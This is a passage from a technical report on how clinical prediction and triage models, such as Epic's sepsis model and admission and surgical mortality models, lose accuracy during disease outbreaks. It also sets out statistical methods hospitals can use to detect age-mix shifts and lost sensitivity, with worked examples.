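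The second version ranks patients better but still produces many false alarms. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, published in 2026, covers 227,091 inpatient encounters at four US health systems. The model's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across them, but its positive predictive value was low and its alert burden was high. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, also from 2026, an Epic sepsis model had a sensitivity of 62% at a threshold of 25 and produced about six false alerts for every correct one.

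In 2026, TechTarget reported a meta-analysis by researchers at Northwell Health that gave the Epic Sepsis Model a pooled AUROC of 0.65. The researchers searched for studies published from January 2018 to August 2025, so many of the pooled results were probably for version 1. The figure is therefore not a reliable estimate of the model's performance at a hospital that now uses version 2.

Epic has a separate sepsis model for children. In October 2026, TechTarget's *Epic's pediatric sepsis model misses two-thirds of ED cases* described a test of the model on 166,943 children's emergency visits at eight New York sites. The model detected 36% of the 189 sepsis cases, and its sensitivity was lower in children under 5 than in older children. If that difference is stable, an outbreak that brings in mainly toddlers would reduce the model's overall sensitivity, even in a department that treats only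 children.

### An admission model in Southampton

In *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift*, Duckworth, Chmiel and colleagues (2021) had a known outcome for every patient, which the 24-hospital study lacked. They built a model that predicts at triage whether an adult in the emergency department of Southampton General Hospital will be admitted. Its inputs include age, how the patient arrived, the complaint, vital signs and medical history. They trained it on 40,309 visits. They then tested it on 37,367 later visits from before the first UK lockdown began on 23 March 2020, and on 4,726 visits from then to the end of April.

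The AUROC fell from 0.856 (95% confidence interval 0.852 to 0.859) before lockdown to 0.826 (0.814 to 0.837) after it began. This drop is real but small, and there was no detectable drop in the first weeks of March, when the mix of patients was already changing.

Another measure of accuracy, average precision, improved during the pandemic. It summarises positive predictive value over all thresholds, and it rose because a larger share of visitors needed admission, which made a prediction of "admit" more likely to be right even though the model was no better at distinguishing patients who needed admission from those who did not.

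To explain the loss, Duckworth and colleagues compared the two periods using thresholds that caught 75% of admissions in each. The decline then appeared entirely as more false alarms among patients who went home. However, a hospital using the model would have kept its old threshold, so we can't tell from this comparison how many admissions the model would have missed.

The researchers also used SHAP values to track which inputs affected the predictions. A SHAP value is how much one input raises or lowers the prediction for one patient, compared with not knowing that input. In an invented example, the average patient has a 30% chance of admission, and the model gives an 81-year-old who came by ambulance a 54% chance. Her age adds 15 percentage points, the ambulance adds 12, and her normal breathing rate subtracts 3, for a total difference of 24 points.

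Admissions became more common during the pandemic, which generally made SHAP values larger. Duckworth and colleagues therefore took the absolute value of each SHAP value and divided it by the sum for that patient. In the example, the sum is 30, so age accounts for 50% of the prediction, the ambulance for 40% and breathing rate for 10%. Averaging these percentages over each week's visits gives a curve for each input, and a sudden bend in a curve suggests that the patients or the records have changed.

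The curves for breathing rate, arrival mode and "triage discriminator", a field with more detail about the complaint, rose most. The curves for the number of existing illnesses and the two fields that record the main complaint fell. Some of these changes came from how staff recorded information. The hospital's system had no COVID-19 category at first, so staff entered vague complaints such as "unwell adult" and put the useful information in the discriminator field. They also began recording vital signs for more patients. The breathing rate curve had also peaked in December 2019, probably because of influenza.

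The SHAP values of a locked model depend only on the model and its inputs, so during an outbreak they cannot show directly that the same inputs now lead to a different outcome (concept shift). Duckworth and colleagues suggest reading the curves together with accuracy, since a drop in accuracy while the curves stay flat would point to concept shift. In Southampton the curves and the accuracy changed together, and the researchers say they cannot tell whether there were more patients of a kind for whom the model had always predicted poorly or whether the link between inputs and admission had changed.

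### Surgical mortality models in Munich

A group at the Technical University of Munich studied models that use information available before surgery to predict whether the patient will die in hospital. These are not triage models, but they use similar records, and age is their most important input.

Kagerbauer, Ulm and colleagues (2024), in *Susceptibility of AutoML mortality prediction algorithms to model drift*, used software that automatically builds and tunes models. They trained 269 models on 102,666 operations from June 2014 to December 2019, then tested them on 4,802 operations from January to March 2020 and 2,251 from April and May. The average AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.87, and the area under the precision-recall curve fell from 0.22 to 0.07. Random guessing would give a precision-recall area of about 0.01, because about 1% of patients died in both periods.

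The researchers also tried to make the models more robust in advance by giving older data less weight, training only on the last half of 2019, and rescaling the numerical inputs, but none of these measures prevented the decline.

The median age rose from 56 to 58, and the researchers found the change in ages highly significant (p < 0.001) using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. This test measures the largest gap between the two samples in the share of patients at or below any given age. With samples of 102,666 and 2,251, a gap of about 4 percentage points is enough for p < 0.001. The small p-value therefore means that the ages had almost certainly changed, but the change could still be small.

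Kagerbauer and colleagues report p < 0.001 for the drop in AUROC, but this overstates the evidence that the models lost accuracy, because they treated the 269 models as independent observations. All the models were tested on the same April and May sample, in which only 22 patients died. If those patients happened to be hard to predict, most of the models would have done badly together.

*Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms* (Andonov, Ulm and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper from the same group, gives a better idea of the uncertainty. It followed a decision-tree model of the same type as Southampton's, trained on pre-pandemic data, through four later periods.

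| Period | Median age | Emergencies | Deaths | AUROC (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2014 to March 2020 | 56 | 18.0% | 883 | 0.951 (0.941–0.962) |
| April to May 2020 | 58 | 22.8% | 22 | 0.914 (0.871–0.957) |
| June to September 2020 | 57 | 18.3% | 61 | 0.931 (0.909–0.953) |
| October 2020 to May 2021 | 57 | 19.1% | 125 | 0.944 (0.929–0.959) |
| June to October 2021 | 57 | 19.2% | 65 | 0.944 (0.927–0.961) |

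The published intervals suggest that a drop as large as the one in the first wave would occur by chance roughly one time in ten. The clearest change was in specificity, which fell from 92.7% to 89.4% at a fixed threshold, so false alarms became more common, as they did in Southampton. Sensitivity was 72% before the first wave and 77% during it, but the second figure is based on only 22 deaths, of which the model caught 17.

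Andonov and colleagues also retrained their models with first-wave data included, and most of the retrained models did worse in the months that followed. For June to September 2020, a neural network had an AUROC of 0.907 when trained without the first-wave data and 0.747 when trained with it. Andonov and colleagues conclude that hospitals should avoid retraining too early. But first-wave patients made up only about 2% of the new training data, so some of this difference may be ordinary variation between training runs.

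### How much was due to age

None of these studies isolates the effect of age. Each describes several changes that happened within the same few weeks, and none recalculates accuracy with only the age mix changed.

In the Michigan letter, the explanation closest to a mechanism is about fever rather than age. If fever used to suggest a bacterial infection and now often means COVID-19, that is concept shift. The letter's checklist lists new demographics and new diseases as separate causes of trouble, and Singh later called COVID-19 a "black swan" event, the checklist's term for a new disease. Demographic change may have contributed, but the letter includes no figures for it.

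The 24-hospital counts make it unlikely that age was the main reason for the extra alerts. Suppose that before the pandemic, 15% of inpatients over 65 and 5% of younger inpatients had an alert on a given day. If 44% of inpatients were over 65, these rates would give the observed average of 9.4%. Even if all 6,634 remaining patients had been over 65, there would have been 995 alerts, but there were 1,363. Age alone could explain the increase only if older patients had triggered alerts far more often than assumed here and had then filled nearly every bed. These alert rates are invented. Wong and colleagues could have calculated real ones, but they report no results by age.

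An estimate is harder for Southampton. The average age of patients rose, and age was one of the three most important inputs overall, but it was not among the three whose influence rose most or the three whose influence fell most. This suggests that age was not the main source of change in the model's predictions. Age could still have affected accuracy, because the model can make more mistakes about the patients now arriving even if an input's influence stays the same. Fewer people were walking in with minor injuries, which changed the patients' ages, mode of arrival and severity of illness at the same time. Hospital staff were also deciding whom to admit under new rules.

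The Munich figures give a rough upper limit on how much the change in patients' ages could have lowered the AUROC. The published medians and quartiles suggest that the share of older patients rose by about 4 percentage points. In the AUROC formula given earlier, this changes the age shares by about 4 points among patients who died and among those who survived. Even if the model ranked some combinations of ages 20 points better than others, the AUROC could change by at most 0.2 × (0.04 + 0.04), or 0.016. Under these assumptions, age could account for less than half of the observed drop of 0.037, and probably much less, because the limit assumes that the whole shift was in the most damaging direction.

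The later periods weakly support the same conclusion. By the second wave, the AUROC had almost recovered, and the share of emergencies, which had jumped when the hospital postponed planned surgery, was close to normal again. The median age was still a year above its old level.

Severity does not obviously explain the models' decline in Munich either. Anaesthetists grade patients' general health from 1 to 5, and the share in grade 3 was 19.6% in the training data, 25.2% in January to March 2020 and 26.2% in April and May. Most of that rise came before the first wave, when the models were still performing well. Kagerbauer and colleagues think a change in inputs is the likeliest explanation, but they also see signs of concept shift, because the models that did best during the pandemic relied on different inputs from those that did best before it. However, the 269 models were compared on only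 22 deaths, so which one did best is partly a matter of luck.

None of the three models is known to have been certified. The Southampton and Munich models were never on sale, and Epic's was widely used, apparently without FDA clearance. No certified accuracy figure went out of date, but the cases are indirect evidence that models of this general kind can lose some accuracy, or produce far more alerts, within weeks.

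The missing analysis would not have been difficult, because Duckworth and colleagues had outcomes for 37,367 visits from before lockdown. Weighting those visits to match the ages of the 4,726 later patients would give the AUROC expected from the new age mix alone. Any further drop to the observed 0.826 would have another cause. Breaking a shift down by age is also feasible. A Toronto monitoring study, *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, did this and found that among patients under 65, the younger the patients were, the more the data had changed.

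## Detecting the shift before outcomes are known

A hospital knows every patient's age on arrival, but it may wait days or weeks for the confirmed outcomes that show whether the triage model's flags were right. In the meantime it can check whether its patients still resemble those in the certification test set. Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, describe this as comparing a recent window of patients with a reference group, and raising an alarm when the difference exceeds a limit set in advance. (In this section a flag is still the model's signal about one patient, while an alarm is a monitor's signal about the patients as a group.)

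### Comparing age bands with the test set

In the invented hospital from the earlier example, 30% of test patients were aged 18–44, 30% were 45–64 and 40% were 65 or over. The outbreak eventually changes this mix to 60, 25 and 15%. Early on, the mix has moved only a fifth of the way, to 36, 29 and 35%. Out of 200 patients, that is 72, 58 and 70 people, while the test set's shares would give 60, 60 and 80. The chi-square statistic squares each difference, divides it by the expected number and adds up the results:

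χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected = 12²/60 + 2²/60 + 10²/80 = 3.7

The usual alarm limit for three age bands is 5.99, because chance alone would push this statistic above that only 5% of the time if the age mix had not changed. The hospital's value of 3.7 is below the limit, so it gets no alarm. With 500 patients in the same proportions, the statistic would be 9.3, which would trigger the alarm.

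These values apply to a week in which the shares are exactly 36, 29 and 35%. Random variation in the shares adds about 2 to the statistic on average, so over many weeks it would average 5.7 with 200 patients a week and 11.3 with 500. The hospital would get an alarm in roughly 40% of weeks with 200 patients and nearly 80% of weeks with 500.

Another common measure, the population stability index, comes from credit scoring and uses shares instead of counts:

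index = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

The index is 0.018 for the early shift. A common rule of thumb is to ignore values below 0.1 and treat those above 0.25 as a large change, so this shift would not trigger an alarm, even with a million patients. The table shows the invented hospital as its patients change from the test mix to the full outbreak mix. The last column gives the sensitivity that the hospital would calculate by reweighting.

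| 18–44 / 45–64 / 65 or over | χ², 50 patients | χ², 200 patients | χ², 500 patients | Stability index | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 / 30 / 40% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 89.6% |
| 36 / 29 / 35% | 0.9 | 3.7 | 9.3 | 0.018 | 88.7% |
| 45 / 27.5 / 27.5% | 5.8 | 23.2 | 58.1 | 0.11 | 87.0% |
| 60 / 25 / 15% | 23.2 | 92.9 | 232.3 | 0.46 | 83.2% |

At the full outbreak mix, 50 patients are enough for both measures to give an alarm. They give different results for the early shift because chi-square grows with the number of patients and the index does not. For small shifts, the index nearly equals chi-square divided by the number of patients. The index therefore measures the size of the change, whereas chi-square measures how hard the change is to explain by chance.

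Chi-square is too sensitive in large samples. With a little over 10,000 patients, it exceeds its limit when a single percentage point shifts from the oldest age band to the youngest. The index is too high in small samples, and with ten age bands and 50 patients it would average roughly 0.2 even if the age distribution had not changed.

Neither measure quantifies the model's loss of accuracy. The early shift lowers this model's sensitivity by less than one percentage point, so an alarm at 500 patients would be correct but not yet important. It would be useful, though, because the age mix may still be changing.

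The English figures from spring 2020 provide a real example. Patients aged 65 or older made up 26.9% of emergency patients, up from 23.5% a year earlier. With only two age bands, the limit is 3.84, which a department would reach after about 600 patients. The 109 departments averaged about 150 visits a day each, so an age count could have detected the completed shift in about four days. However, as calculated earlier, a rise of that size hardly changes the invented model's sensitivity.

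### Which patients to compare with

A hospital can compare its current patients with the certification test set to check whether the certified figures apply to them, and with its patients from the same weeks of earlier years to check whether something unusual is happening. Many hospitals need both comparisons because their patients differ from the test patients from the first day. Annalise-AI's test cohorts had mean ages between 62 and 67, so a hospital whose X-ray patients average 50 would get an alarm every week if it compared them only with the test set. Such a hospital would do better to account for this permanent gap once, by recalculating the error rates at installation, and then watch for departures from its own normal patient mix.

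The normal age mix also changes with the season. Suppose people aged 65 or over normally make up 44% of the hospital's patients in January and 36% in July. With 1,000 patients a week, comparing each week with the yearly average of 40% triggers alarms in both months of an ordinary year. If an outbreak then brings in enough young adults to lower January's share to 40%, the alarms stop, because the share now matches the yearly average.

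Comparing with the same weeks in earlier years avoids this, but the match is imperfect because Easter and school holidays move, and RSV can arrive two months early, as it did in Suzhou. Several earlier years are a safer baseline than one, which may have been abnormal. For example, a US hospital that used the winter of 2020–21 as its baseline, when few young children came in, would have had an alarm when they returned.

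Some monitoring systems instead compare each week with the few months before it. This adjusts for seasons, but outbreak patients also become part of the baseline. If the age mix moves by one percentage point a week, each week looks much like the recent past, and after half a year the patients can be very different from the test set without any alarm. Zhou, Chen and Lipton (2023) cite an analysis of US data in which the ages of COVID-19 cases kept shifting like this throughout the pandemic. A hospital that uses a moving baseline should therefore also keep a fixed one.

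### False alarms and small hospitals

A 5% limit gives one false alarm in 20 tests on average. A hospital that tests weekly can expect two or three false alarms a year and has a 93% chance of at least one. Staff who have investigated several false alarms may be slow to react to a real shift.

To keep the chance of any false alarm in a year below 5%, the hospital can divide the 5% by 52, which raises the limit from 5.99 to about 13.9. This delays detection, because the early shift would then need about 750 patients to reach the limit instead of about 320. The hospital could instead act only on alarms in two consecutive weeks. If the weeks are independent, false alarms in two consecutive weeks would occur about once in eight years, and waiting for the second alarm adds only a week.

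Successive tests are not always independent, however. A monitor that tests the last 14 days of data every day reuses 13 of those days each time, so one odd day can cause false alarms for two weeks. Patients may not be independent either. An outbreak in a care home can send ten residents to the hospital in one afternoon, and a chi-square test counts them as ten independent observations. A hospital can allow for both problems by running its monitor on records from several past years and choosing an alarm threshold that would have produced a tolerable number of alarms.

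The main problem for small hospitals is seeing enough patients in time. A hospital needs about 520 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting the early shift with a single test. At 50 patients a week, that would take about ten weeks, which is too long for a wave as concentrated as Ontario's H1N1. The full outbreak mix would still be obvious within a week, and in the invented example, large shifts like this are the ones that matter for accuracy.

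Neighbouring hospitals could combine their counts of patients in each age band. Each hospital should first subtract the number it normally expects in each band. Otherwise, the combined age mix would change whenever a hospital with older patients had a busy week. Combining counts works only if the outbreak affects the hospitals similarly, and in the 24-hospital sepsis study, the smaller hospitals varied more than the larger ones.

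### Methods for many variables or for images

An age count misses any change within an age band, such as the slower breathing of the Changwon children during COVID-19. According to Dolin and colleagues, a model can also lose accuracy because of new equipment, new protocols or changes in how staff collect data, none of which has to change patients' ages. Sometimes the ages are unavailable, as when a hospital sends a manufacturer images without them. In those cases, monitoring has to use the images themselves, the model's other inputs or its outputs.

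The simplest approach is to test each input separately with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which the Munich group used for age. In the early shift, 36% of patients are 44 or younger, against 30%. If this 6-point gap is the largest at any age, it would take about 500 patients to be significant at the 5% level. A model with 100 inputs requires 100 such tests, and about five would give false alarms in an ordinary week. Dividing the 5% by 100 fixes this but makes each test much less sensitive. Separate tests also miss changes in how inputs are combined. If fever cases move from the old to the young while the overall share of patients with fever and the overall age mix stay the same, neither the fever test nor the age test detects the change.

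Maximum mean discrepancy compares whole patients instead. It needs a rule, called a kernel, that gives any two patients a similarity score, usually near 1 if they are alike and near 0 if they are very different. The calculation then takes the average similarity of pairs within the old group, of pairs within the new group, and of pairs with one patient from each:

discrepancy² = (average within old) + (average within new) − 2 × (average between old and new)

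If the groups come from the same population, patients resemble those in the other group as much as those in their own, and the squared discrepancy is close to zero. The simplest kernel scores two patients 1 if they are in the same age band and 0 otherwise. For the full outbreak mix, the average score is 0.34 within one group, 0.445 within the other and 0.315 between them. The squared discrepancy is therefore 0.34 + 0.445 − 2 × 0.315 = 0.155, which equals the sum of the squared differences between the band shares (0.30² + 0.05² + 0.25²). With a richer kernel, the same formula works for a hundred inputs or for an image summarised as a list of numbers.

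To decide whether 0.155 is large, the analyst shuffles all the patients into two random groups, recalculates the discrepancy, and repeats this perhaps a thousand times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a value at least as large as 0.155, the analyst raises an alarm.

In a classifier two-sample test, the analyst trains a second model to tell test-set patients from recent ones, then tries it on patients held out from training. If nothing has changed, the model can only guess. On 1,000 held-out patients, half from each group, it would be unlikely to get more than about 52.6% right by chance. A model that used only the age band could get 65% right after the full outbreak shift, but only 53% after the early one.

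In the fourth method, the analyst runs the locked triage model on old and new patients and compares the two sets of scores, for example with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. However many inputs the model takes, the analyst only has to compare one score per patient, or a few if the model looks for several findings. A related method, used in Southampton, tracks SHAP values, which measure how much each input influences the scores.

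The four methods need different data. The classifier and the discrepancy test need the certification test set and the new patients' records in one place. The manufacturer usually has the test set and the hospital has the records, so one of them has to share patient data. Comparing scores requires only a list of the scores from the original test. An age count requires only the share of test patients in each age group, which a manufacturer could print in its public summary.

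### How many images a shift takes

The number of images needed to detect a shift depends greatly on the kind of shift. In *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024) used 130,486 photographs of the retina and a model that grades damage from diabetes. The model's sensitivity for disease needing referral ranged from 50% to 79% between ethnic groups, so a change in patients could matter a good deal. They created shifts by repeatedly drawing new images from only one subgroup, then counted how often each method detected the difference. The table gives the results for the classifier test, which performed best overall.

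| New images | Images from each group, for training and testing | Shifts detected |
|---|---|---|
| Unreadable images only | 150 | 100% |
| Lowest acceptable quality only | 1,000 | 100% |
| Patients with other diseases, such as cataract, only | 1,000 | 100% |
| Women only | 30,500 | 79% |

Human experts can see poor image quality, but they cannot tell a patient's sex from a retinal photograph. The classifier needed 30,000 training images to detect a change in patients' sex, and still missed a fifth of the shifts. The original images were 60% from women, so a hospital that recorded sex could have noticed the change after six patients, because six women in a row would occur less than 5% of the time without a shift. If the relevant characteristic is in the record, counting it is far more efficient than inferring it from images.

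Koch and colleagues did not test a shift in age. The shifts they tested were extreme, and detecting an outbreak that only partly changed the patient mix would require more images. When they varied the strength of a shift in image quality, all the methods detected weaker shifts less often.

A result of "no shift" may also mean that the detector is weak. In one comparison, the standard classifier detected every quality shift with 500 test images from each group, but a small four-layer network detected only 18% of them. A hospital that buys monitoring software should therefore ask which shifts the software detected in testing and with how many patients.

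*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) tested whether changes in patients' ages could be detected in 239,235 chest X-rays from a three-site hospital system in Ontario. The best method summarised each X-ray as a short list of numbers, added the outputs of a model trained to detect 14 findings, and measured the maximum mean discrepancy between samples of 4,000 earlier and 4,000 newer images. It detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18–35, but did not detect an increase in patients aged 65 or over until it reached 30%.

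The researchers first thought that rare groups might be easier to detect, since patients aged 18–35 were 6% of the total and those over 65 were 62%. But the method detected an increase in inpatients, the most common type, more easily than one in outpatients, so they leave the question open. The result is discouraging for an outbreak that fills a hospital with older people. An age count would have passed its limit within about 30 patients, whether the 30% increase is relative or in percentage points.

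Sample size also mattered when Kore and colleagues increased the share of men. With 4,000 images they could detect a 40% increase, but with 500 they detected no increase of any size they tried. They note that a large provider may take days to collect 4,000 chest X-rays and a small one may take months, by which time a warning may be too late.

### Two-week windows in Toronto

The Toronto study, *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, tried such monitoring on records from 2010 to August 2020 for 143,049 adults (mean age 68) on the general medical wards of seven hospitals. A model predicted whether each patient would die in the hospital within two weeks, updating the prediction once a day. Each day the researchers used maximum mean discrepancy to compare the model's outputs for the last 14 days with those for earlier patients. They chose 14 days partly because the average stay was just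 under two weeks.

The experiment that found stronger shifts at younger ages compared groups of patients, not periods of time. Still, its result suggests that an influx of young adults on these wards would be easier to detect than an influx of older people. The Ontario X-ray results suggest the same.

The monitor detected no shift over the COVID-19 period as a whole, but it did detect one in April 2020, during the first wave and Ontario's first lockdown. Pooling several months had diluted the change, much as the yearly average hid the peak week of H1N1. The window needs to be short enough to reveal a brief outbreak but long enough to include enough patients.

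Some alarms came from changes in testing rather than changes in the patients. At one hospital, doctors changed how often they ordered two blood tests, one for heart failure and one for clots, and each change caused a shift. These shifts were harmful, because the model's AUROC for patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12. An upgrade to a more sensitive troponin test, used to diagnose heart attacks, caused no detectable shift at two other hospitals.

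The researchers then used alarms to decide when to retrain the model. This worked better than retraining on a fixed schedule or leaving the model locked during the pandemic. The best version retrained on the previous 60 days of data when a test on 1,000 encounters gave a p-value below 0.01. Detection doesn't require confirmed outcomes but retraining does, so a hospital could get an alarm in the second week of an outbreak and still have to wait for outcomes before retraining.

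The study reports that alarm-triggered retraining raised the AUROC by 0.44 compared with the locked model, which is hard to believe. AUROC cannot exceed 1, so the locked model would have scored 0.56 at most, hardly better than guessing, yet the study elsewhere gives values between 0.75 and 0.87 for the main groups of diagnoses. A misplaced decimal point is one possible explanation. Retraining may well have helped, but 0.44 is not a reliable estimate of how much.

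A single hospital would also struggle to use this method. If the patients were spread evenly over the seven hospitals and the whole period, each hospital admitted about 73 every two weeks and would have needed about six months to collect 1,000 patients.

### Counting the flags

The easiest output to monitor is the share of patients the model flags. Guan and colleagues include the frequency of each prediction among the outputs a hospital can track without confirmed outcomes. The hospital should divide the number of flags by the number of patients, because a raw count can hide a change, as it did at first in the 24-hospital sepsis study.

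Monitoring the flag rate detects a change in ages more slowly than counting patients by age. In the invented test set, the model flags 8% of patients aged 18–44, 17.5% of those aged 45–64 and 35% of the oldest. The early shift lowers the overall rate from 21.7% to 20.3%, and the hospital would need about 3,200 patients to distinguish this from chance, ten times as many as with an age count. The full outbreak mix lowers the rate to 14.6%, which takes about 130 patients to detect, compared with 13 for an age count.

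The flag rate is even worse at revealing missed cases. In the earlier example, where the new disease causes few abnormal vital signs in young adults, the model misses an additional 12 urgent patients out of 4,000, and the flag rate drops only from 14.6% to 14.3%, which nobody would notice.

Flag rates are more useful when the hospital breaks them down by age, which it can do from its own records without results from the manufacturer. Multiplying each age band's usual flag rate by its new share of patients, then adding the results, gives the overall rate to expect if only the age mix has changed. If the invented hospital expects 14.6% on this basis but observes 22%, the age mix cannot explain the difference, so the patients within the bands, or the data about them, must also have changed. An age count would have revealed only the change in age mix.

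The flag rate also measures how much work the model creates for staff. At Michigan, the committee might have learned from a weekly count by age whether the extra sepsis alerts came from older patients or from higher scores at every age.

### What an alarm establishes

An alarm is evidence that the patients, or the data about them, have changed, but the change may be harmless or even helpful. If the invented hospital's age mix shifts towards older patients, to 20, 30 and 50%, chi-square reaches 11.7 with only 200 patients, three times its value for the early shift towards young adults. But sensitivity rises to 91.1%, because the model is best at finding urgent cases in old people. Specificity falls to 86.5%, so staff get more false flags. Whether the hospital is worse off overall depends on how busy the staff are.

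Kore and colleagues' monitor detected the arrival of COVID-19 and, after a delay, the end of the first wave, while the X-ray model's average AUROC stayed about the same. That average covered 14 findings, and they showed in other experiments that results for single findings can change when the average does not. The stable average is therefore only weak evidence that the model was safe.

Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful*, constructed a case in which harm was impossible. Their chest X-ray models first turn an image into 1,024 numbers, h, and a final layer then calculates the outputs as

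z = Wh + b

where W and b are fixed. Some changes in h cancel out in this step. If δ is a change for which Wδ = 0, then W(h + δ) + b is the same as before. The researchers added such changes to the internal numbers for the new images, so the data looked different but every output stayed the same. A monitor of the internal numbers gave an alarm in all six trials, and a monitor of five of the outputs gave none. Each alarm was correct about the data, but no patient's result had changed.

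A monitor that checks only the model's outputs can miss changes in the images. Across 30 artificial changes, such as blurring and altered contrast, the monitor of the model's internal numbers raised an alarm in 97% of trials and the output monitor in 52%. An output monitor can also miss a real loss of accuracy, because the scores for a new group of patients may look ordinary and still be wrong.

Badea and colleagues also examined whether any signal could predict how much accuracy would be lost. The average change in predicted probabilities predicted the loss fairly well for the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Its errors were less than half those from assuming an average loss. For AUROC, however, its errors were 63% larger than those from assuming an average loss. The tests used altered images instead of new patients, and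 the two main models had AUROCs of only 0.73 and 0.71 on these X-rays, so the exact figures may not carry over to a triage product. The results provide no evidence that a hospital could monitor inputs or scores instead of confirmed outcomes.

The absence of an alarm is no proof of safety either, since an age count cannot detect concept shift.

Koch and colleagues recommend investigating the cause and likely consequences of an alarm, and stress that not every shift calls for a correction. Kore and colleagues suggest using alarms to decide when to pay for new expert readings. If a hospital's age count triggers an alarm, the hospital could first recalculate the model's error rates for the new age mix, which takes minutes if it has results by age band. Clinicians could then review a sample of recent patients in the age band that has grown, including patients the model did not flag, since any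 missed cases would be among them.

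## Detecting lost accuracy from confirmed outcomes

A hospital can tell whether a triage model is making more errors than before only once it knows which patients were truly urgent. Tests of the model's inputs, such as age counts, show that the patients have changed, but not whether the model still identifies the urgent ones.

### Why outcomes come late

Some outcomes are quick and easy to collect. If a model predicts death or intensive care within 24 hours, the hospital's records show the result a day later for every patient, whether or not the model flagged them. Diagnoses take longer to confirm. For sepsis, physicians may have to read the whole chart and agree on when the illness began, as they did in Bayesian Health's test.

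Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, suggest tracking an earlier outcome when the one the model predicts takes a long time to confirm. For example, a hospital whose model predicts 30-day survival could track how well it predicts survival to day 5. They accept a less exact substitute than they would in a drug trial, because a false alarm about a model does much less harm than a wrong conclusion about a treatment.

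Dolin and colleagues list billing codes and laboratory results as other substitutes, but warn that these add noise and can become less reliable over time. That is likely to happen during an outbreak. COVID-19, for example, had no diagnosis code in March 2020, so a monitor that relied on codes would have misclassified many of the patients who mattered most.

### Patients without a flag

Staff find out whether a flag was right when they see the patient, but nobody routinely checks unflagged patients. In the invented outbreak, the model flags 583 of 4,000 patients, 283 of them correctly, and misses 57 urgent patients. A hospital that checked only flagged patients would see the positive predictive value fall from 51.6% to 48.5%. If the new disease also made the model miss another 12 urgent young adults, the value would fall to 47.5%, a drop that looks like noise. The hospital cannot calculate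 sensitivity from flagged patients alone, because they include none of the urgent patients the model missed.

To fix this, the hospital can review a random sample of the patients the model did not flag. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* discusses software that would report normal X-rays without a radiologist, and proposes that radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays the software called normal. Incident reports would be a poor substitute, according to the article, because staff report so few problems with medical devices.

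Suppose the invented hospital reviews the charts of one in ten of its 3,417 unflagged patients. Reviewers should find about six urgent patients in the 342 charts. Each represents ten patients, so the estimated number of missed cases would be close to the true 57, and the estimated sensitivity close to the true 83.2%. This method is right on average but very imprecise, because reviewers could easily find two urgent patients or eleven by chance, giving an estimated sensitivity of 93% or 72%.

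The hospital can learn more from the same number of charts by sampling some score ranges more heavily than others. Missed patients probably often have scores just below the threshold, so reviewers can draw a larger share of charts from that range and give each of those charts less weight to compensate. They should still include some patients with very low scores, because the model could give such scores to urgent cases of a new disease.

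### How long detection takes

The certified sensitivity in the example is 89.6%, and the outbreak's age mix lowers it to 83.2%. The number of urgent patients needed to detect such a fall is

n = [(1.645 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

where p₀ is the old sensitivity and p₁ the new one. The 1.645 allows a 5% chance of a false alarm in a one-sided test, and the 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting the fall. The result is about 165 urgent patients. With 8.5% of patients urgent, the hospital must wait for some 1,940 arrivals, or about 19 days at 100 a day. If confirming outcomes takes another week, the answer comes after 26 days. The model will have missed about 28 of the 165 urgent patients by then, compared with 17 at its certified sensitivity.

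That delay is long for an outbreak. About 30% of Ontario's H1N1 cases in autumn 2009 fell in a single week, so this kind of monitor would have produced a result after much of the wave had passed. In spring 2020, US emergency visits fell from normal to their lowest point in about a month. The test would have been more useful in a wave that lasted two or three months. A hospital with 30 arrivals a day would need 65 days plus the wait for outcomes, which is too slow for almost any wave.

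The 19-day estimate is also optimistic because it treats the certified 89.6% as exact, although that figure comes from only 500 urgent test patients. Allowing for that uncertainty raises the requirement to roughly 250 urgent patients, or a month of arrivals. The estimate also assumes that the hospital learns the outcome of every unflagged patient. The next table shows the effect of reviewing fewer of them. It leaves out the patients who are flagged, about 15 a day, because the hospital needs their outcomes in any case.

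| Unflagged patients reviewed | Charts a day | Days of arrivals needed | Charts in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 85 | 19 | 1,660 |
| Half | 43 | 36 | 1,560 |
| A quarter | 21 | 71 | 1,510 |
| A tenth | 9 | 173 | 1,480 |

A hospital needs to review about the same total number of charts to detect a fall in accuracy whether it reviews every chart or a small random sample, so sampling mostly spreads the work over a longer period. In an outbreak, the hospital would do better to review every chart for three weeks than a tenth of them for six months.

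A test threshold that sounds reasonable can make it impossible to detect lost accuracy during an outbreak. Dolin and colleagues describe two options: testing whether performance has dropped by more than a tolerated amount, or testing whether it is below a fixed minimum. If the hypothetical hospital tolerates a drop of 5 points, it has to show that the actual drop of 6.4 points exceeds 5, which takes about 4,400 urgent patients, or 17 months. If it sets a minimum of 80%, the goal Aidoc used before certification, a model with a true sensitivity of 83.2% passes however long the hospital waits.

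### A weekly control chart

The calculation above describes one test on patients who all arrived after accuracy fell. A hospital seldom knows when accuracy began to fall, so it has to keep testing. Control charts, which factories and hospital quality departments have used for decades, are designed for repeated testing. According to Feng and colleagues, the charts separate the ordinary variation of a stable system from variation that has a specific new cause.

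The simplest chart plots one percentage a week. SigmaZone, a maker of statistical software, gives the lower limit as

lower limit = p̄ − k √(p̄(1 − p̄) / n)

where p̄ is the normal percentage, n the number of patients that week and k the number of standard errors allowed. The usual default for k is 3, according to the software manual *Constructing Charts for Proportion Nonconforming (p Charts)*.

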